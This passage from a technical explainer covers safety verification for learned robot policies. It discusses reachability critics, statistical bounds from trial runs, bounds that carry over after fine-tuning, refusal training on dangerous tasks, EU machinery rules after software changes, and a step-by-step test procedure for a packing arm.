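A robot that can avoid harm may still fail to do so. If the arm moves at 0.9 m/s with the person 1 m away, V(s) is positive, but a policy that never brakes will break the rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore also define a value for each policy, and engineers need this value to decide whether to freeze that policy.

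Setting the packing arm's speed to 0.8 times its distance from the person, with a maximum of 0.8 m/s, would make it safe in this example. The arm then never has to brake harder than 1.92 m/s², which is within its braking power, and it moves at 0.2 m/s when the person is 0.25 m away.

### ShieldVLA: learning reachability from camera images

A robot that sees through a camera usually has no equations for what will happen next. In September 2026, Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, trained a network called a safety critic to estimate reachability from images. For an action a that leads from state s to state s′, where the robot takes action a′, the critic learns:

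Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)}

An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs. This one takes the minimum, so a long safe stretch can't make up for one collision.

The discount γ, a number just below 1, makes learning more stable but understates distant dangers. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable collision n steps ahead, where it is −1. The formula then gives a value of 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is −0.81 ten steps before the collision but positive at 69 steps or more. The error matters little for an arm that can stop within a second, but it could mislead engineers about a heavy vehicle.

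The critic also needs a margin for each image. A vision-language model rates five kinds of danger from 0 to 1, and the program adds up the ratings with these weights:

- closeness to an obstacle: 5
- movement towards an obstacle: 4
- contact with an obstacle: 5
- an obstacle hidden from view: 2
- lack of room to manoeuvre: 3

For example, ratings of 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 give 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1.2 = 7.2 out of 19. A simple statistical model then converts this total into a positive or negative margin. It learns the boundary from one label per run, so calm images from a run that later ends in a collision also count as unsafe.

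During fine-tuning, the policy learns only from the task reward in states where the critic's value is above a threshold. In other states, it learns only to choose safer actions. Reward therefore can't offset danger in the same state, as it can under FOSP's selection rule.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA, which penalises the average cost. They tested both on five simulated tasks with 200 runs each. A run counted as a success only if it reached the goal without any violations.

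| Simulated task | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a car around obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Drive a small robot indoors | 34% | 54% | 14.60 | 6.90 |
| Move a household robot to a place | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetch an object | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Reach past an obstacle with a Franka arm | 34% | 45% | 13.40 | 3.50 |

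Success rose by 13 percentage points on average, and the total cost over the five tasks fell by 55%, close to the 57% in the paper's abstract. But every task still had violations, and the Franka arm completed fewer than half of its runs safely, so none of these policies is safe enough to freeze for work near people.

Tayal and Nambi also used the same critic as an ordinary penalty on the small indoor robot, which gave a cost of 7.8 and a success rate of 33%. Most of the safety gain over SafeVLA therefore seems to come from the critic and its image ratings, while separating reward from safety mainly helped the robot finish its task.

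ShieldVLA's policy can pick up errors from its safety critic, as FOSP's can from its critics, so the critic is an unreliable final check on the policy. The critic also needs experience of nearly dangerous situations, which is scarce when accidents are rare. Engineers should therefore check the result with a physical calculation or trials.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Trials need no model of the robot. If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

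p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives this formula for robot tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives a more general one for tests with some failures, which uses a beta distribution. Together they produce these upper bounds:

| Number of runs | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
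| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Most of the real-robot tests in the earlier sections used about 20 runs per task. Even if every run had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as one in seven or eight. The SeC-Learning Machine's walking robot stayed within its limits in five plotted episodes. Even if these had been independent runs of one fixed policy, they would only have ruled out failure rates above 45%.

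The more often the danger arises, the lower the bound on the failure rate must be. If twenty people a day come within the packing arm's reach, a failure rate of 1% means one violation every five days on average. Engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to rule out a rate higher than one every fifty days.

A requirement of zero collisions also means little unless it specifies the number of runs. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a test that a policy passes only if it has no collisions, drops at most 3% of objects, succeeds in at least 92% of grasps and meets two other limits. A policy that collides in 3% of runs has a 54% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision.

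The formulas assume that the runs are independent, but according to *Physical AI*, shared equipment, the same operator or continuous operation can make robot trials depend on each other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting objects instead of runs when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. By the same reasoning, 300 runs with one dummy in one jacket are weak evidence of how the arm responds to people in general.

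Engineers also have to set the number of trials in advance, because otherwise they could stop whenever the results happen to look good. Sequential tests allow early stopping by correcting for repeated checks of the data. *Physical AI* describes one that compares policies using 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32% fewer than other tests of equal accuracy.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to measurements other than success or failure. Such tests would help when retesting the packing arm after fine-tuning. If the arm's highest speed near a person rises from 0.10 to 0.24 m/s, it still passes every run, but the measurements show that it has lost most of its safety margin.

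Testing many candidate policies also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If engineers train 20 such policies and test each 300 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for fresh evidence, or a statistical correction, when test results influence later choices. They also point out that risks add up over updates. If the chance of a violation is at most 1% in each of ten rounds of fine-tuning, the chance of a violation in any of the ten is at most 10%.

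### SPoRt: carrying a safety bound over to a new policy

Fine-tuning changes the policy, so the earlier trials no longer directly apply. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, show how to keep a weaker version of the old bound without testing the new policy. Their method requires that, in every state, the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the old policy did. The bound on the failure rate is then:

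new bound = old bound × α^T

T is the maximum number of steps in a run. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action and each response from the surroundings. If only the policy changes, only the action probabilities change. Each action can become at most α times as likely, so a run of up to T actions can become at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the unsafe runs gives the formula.

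The bound weakens very quickly as runs get longer. This table starts from an old bound of 0.9%, the value in Cloete and colleagues' experiment. A dash means the formula gives more than 100%, so the bound is useless.

| Largest ratio α | 10 steps | 21 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 1.05 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 10.3% | – |
| 1.12 | 2.8% | 9.7% | – | – |
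| 1.25 | 8.4% | 97.6% | – | – |

An arm that receives 20 commands per second takes 100 steps in five seconds.

A ratio close to 1 also leaves little room for learning. Suppose the packing arm draws its speed from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The new curve must be narrower than the old one, because even a slightly wider curve would make extreme speeds many times as likely. With α = 1.12, the average speed in any state can change by at most about 0.011 m/s. At each step, the program replaces the new policy's curve with the closest one that meets the limit, so the bound also applies while the robot is learning.

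Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. They ran the old policy about 10,000 times to get the bound of 0.9%, which counts running out of time as a failure. They had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual to keep the runs short. With α = 1.12, the guarantee allowed a failure rate of almost 10%, but the average time to reach the goal fell by only 2.1%, from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

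The formula was very pessimistic here. With α = 100, a policy trained under the limit reached the goal in about 12 steps, and 1,000 test runs still gave an upper bound of only about 2.5% on the violation rate. When the team instead applied the limit to a policy already trained without regard for the hazard, violations rose substantially at high values of α. Training under the limit therefore seems to help, even where the formula gives no guarantee.

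Engineers could get a 95% confidence upper bound of about 10% on the new policy's failure rate from 30 clean runs. SPoRt's advantage is that it gives a bound before the first run.

The bound also gets worse if the starting conditions change. If the arm moves to a workstation where some starting situations are twice as likely as before, the bound doubles. If the arm can start in a situation that never occurred at the old workstation, such as with a person already within reach, the formula gives no bound.

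### When a safe label expires

A new load or sensor can make even a frozen policy unsafe. If a person walks towards the slower packing arm, which moves at 0.8 times the distance, either change breaks the speed rule:

| Change | Speed with the person 0.25 m away |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 m/s |
| A heavier load cuts braking from 2 to 1.2 m/s per second | 0.39 m/s |
| A new sensor reports the distance 0.1 seconds late | 0.36 m/s |

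The label "safe" applies to a policy only with its original load and sensor. If either changes, Zhou and colleagues recommend rechecking sensing errors, motor limits and control timing before relying on earlier safety evidence.

The same movement can be safe with one object and dangerous with another. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need similar movements but differ in whether the robot should do them. For example, handing a baby a toy is fine, but handing it a knife isn't. It has 51 risky tasks in seven categories, including fire, electricity and privacy.

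The team fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. In simulation, the models got better at the safe tasks during training but also completed more of the dangerous ones. The team then tested one of them, π0, on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction and harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for the baby. They trained a second version on an equal number of examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and then backs away. The table gives completion rates.

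| Task pair | Safe task | Dangerous task | Safe task, with refusal training | Dangerous task, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into a slot or socket | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
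| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Without refusal training, π0 was almost as likely to complete a dangerous task as the safe version of that task. An engineer who tested its handovers only with toys might judge them safe and freeze them, and the frozen policy would then hand over knives too.

The pairs also help separate safety from lack of skill. Early in training, the models rarely completed a dangerous task, but rarely completed a safe one either. Even later, a model could fail at a dangerous task without refusing it. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of dangerous tasks but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61% of them. It often failed only because it dropped the object or missed the target. Further training could fix these errors and make the robot more dangerous.

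Refusal training reduced the average completion rate of dangerous tasks to 0.4% with no loss on the safe ones, so the refusal behaviour might be worth freezing. But even a task with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look or sound alike, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model partly learned surface patterns instead of the reason for refusing.

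They also kept the policy frozen and added a separate vision-language model to block dangerous actions. The model recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test, but none of the hazards to property. Freezing this filter would preserve that failure too.

### What the rules require after a change

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) covers changes to software as well as hardware. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to the corrected dates published by IBF Solutions, applies from 20 January 2027.

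Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine has to assess its conformity with the safety requirements again before putting it back into service. A change after sale counts as substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

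If a warehouse fine-tunes the packing arm on its own initiative and the arm then needs a new light barrier connected to its safety controls, the warehouse would have to carry out the new assessment. If the manufacturer planned the update from the start, its original risk assessment should already cover it.

The Regulation is stricter about safety components that keep learning. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess components that use machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear from that phrase alone whether a network trained before sale and then kept frozen would count. CEMA, the farm-machinery association, adds in *The new machinery regulation is published* that manufacturers must store data on each decision by safety software.

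AI-specific requirements are still changing. In May 2026, the EU removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding safeguards to the machinery rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*).

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for how reliably safety functions such as speed limits must work. A learned speed limit would have to meet these requirements again after retraining, whereas a separate speed limiter that training can't change would be easier to reassess. The standard isn't a law in itself, so following it doesn't replace the legal assessment.

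### A procedure for the packing arm

Engineers could combine these tests as follows:

1. Define the hazard. The arm must not exceed 0.25 m/s with a person within 0.25 m, even if that person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The braking calculation shows that the original arm breaks this rule, so the engineers set its speed to 0.8 times the distance, up to 0.8 m/s. They list dangerous objects, such as open knives, as a separate hazard.

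2. Test the arm. They first check that it packs boxes normally with nobody nearby, since an arm that hardly moves would pass any speed test. Then they move dummies of different sizes towards it from different directions in 300 runs, a number they fix in advance. They record the arm's highest speed near the dummy in each run, as well as whether it broke the rule. They also give it matched tasks with harmless and dangerous objects, and count how often it starts a dangerous task as well as how often it completes one.

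3. Record the conditions. The record includes the heaviest load, the measured braking power, the sensor's position and delay, the assumed walking speed and the permitted objects. It also states that the sensor must detect a person at least 1 m away. The engineers save the software version and a set of sensor readings with the speeds that the arm chose.

4. Freeze the safe speed rule as a separate component that reads the distance sensor directly. The arm moves at the lower of two speeds, the one from this component and the one from the packing policy. The packing policy can then slow the arm down further but can't make it exceed the safe speed. Because the component doesn't depend on the policy's encoder, it avoids the drift that made the frozen head in the first section unsafe.

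5. Fine-tune the packing policy for more boxes per hour. The engineers log both its proposed speed and the arm's actual speed, so that the frozen component can't hide forgetting.

6. Retest every part. The engineers replay the saved sensor readings and check that the frozen component still gives the same speeds. They run the packing policy without its speed limit in simulation to measure forgetting. Then they test the complete arm in 300 new runs with the dummies and repeat the tasks with dangerous objects. If they trained several candidates, they choose one before these final runs begin.

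A single violation in the final 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. The engineers should then fix the cause and start a new series, instead of adding runs until the average looks acceptable. If the arm is later going to lift heavier boxes, the engineers have to measure its braking power again before it handles those boxes near people.
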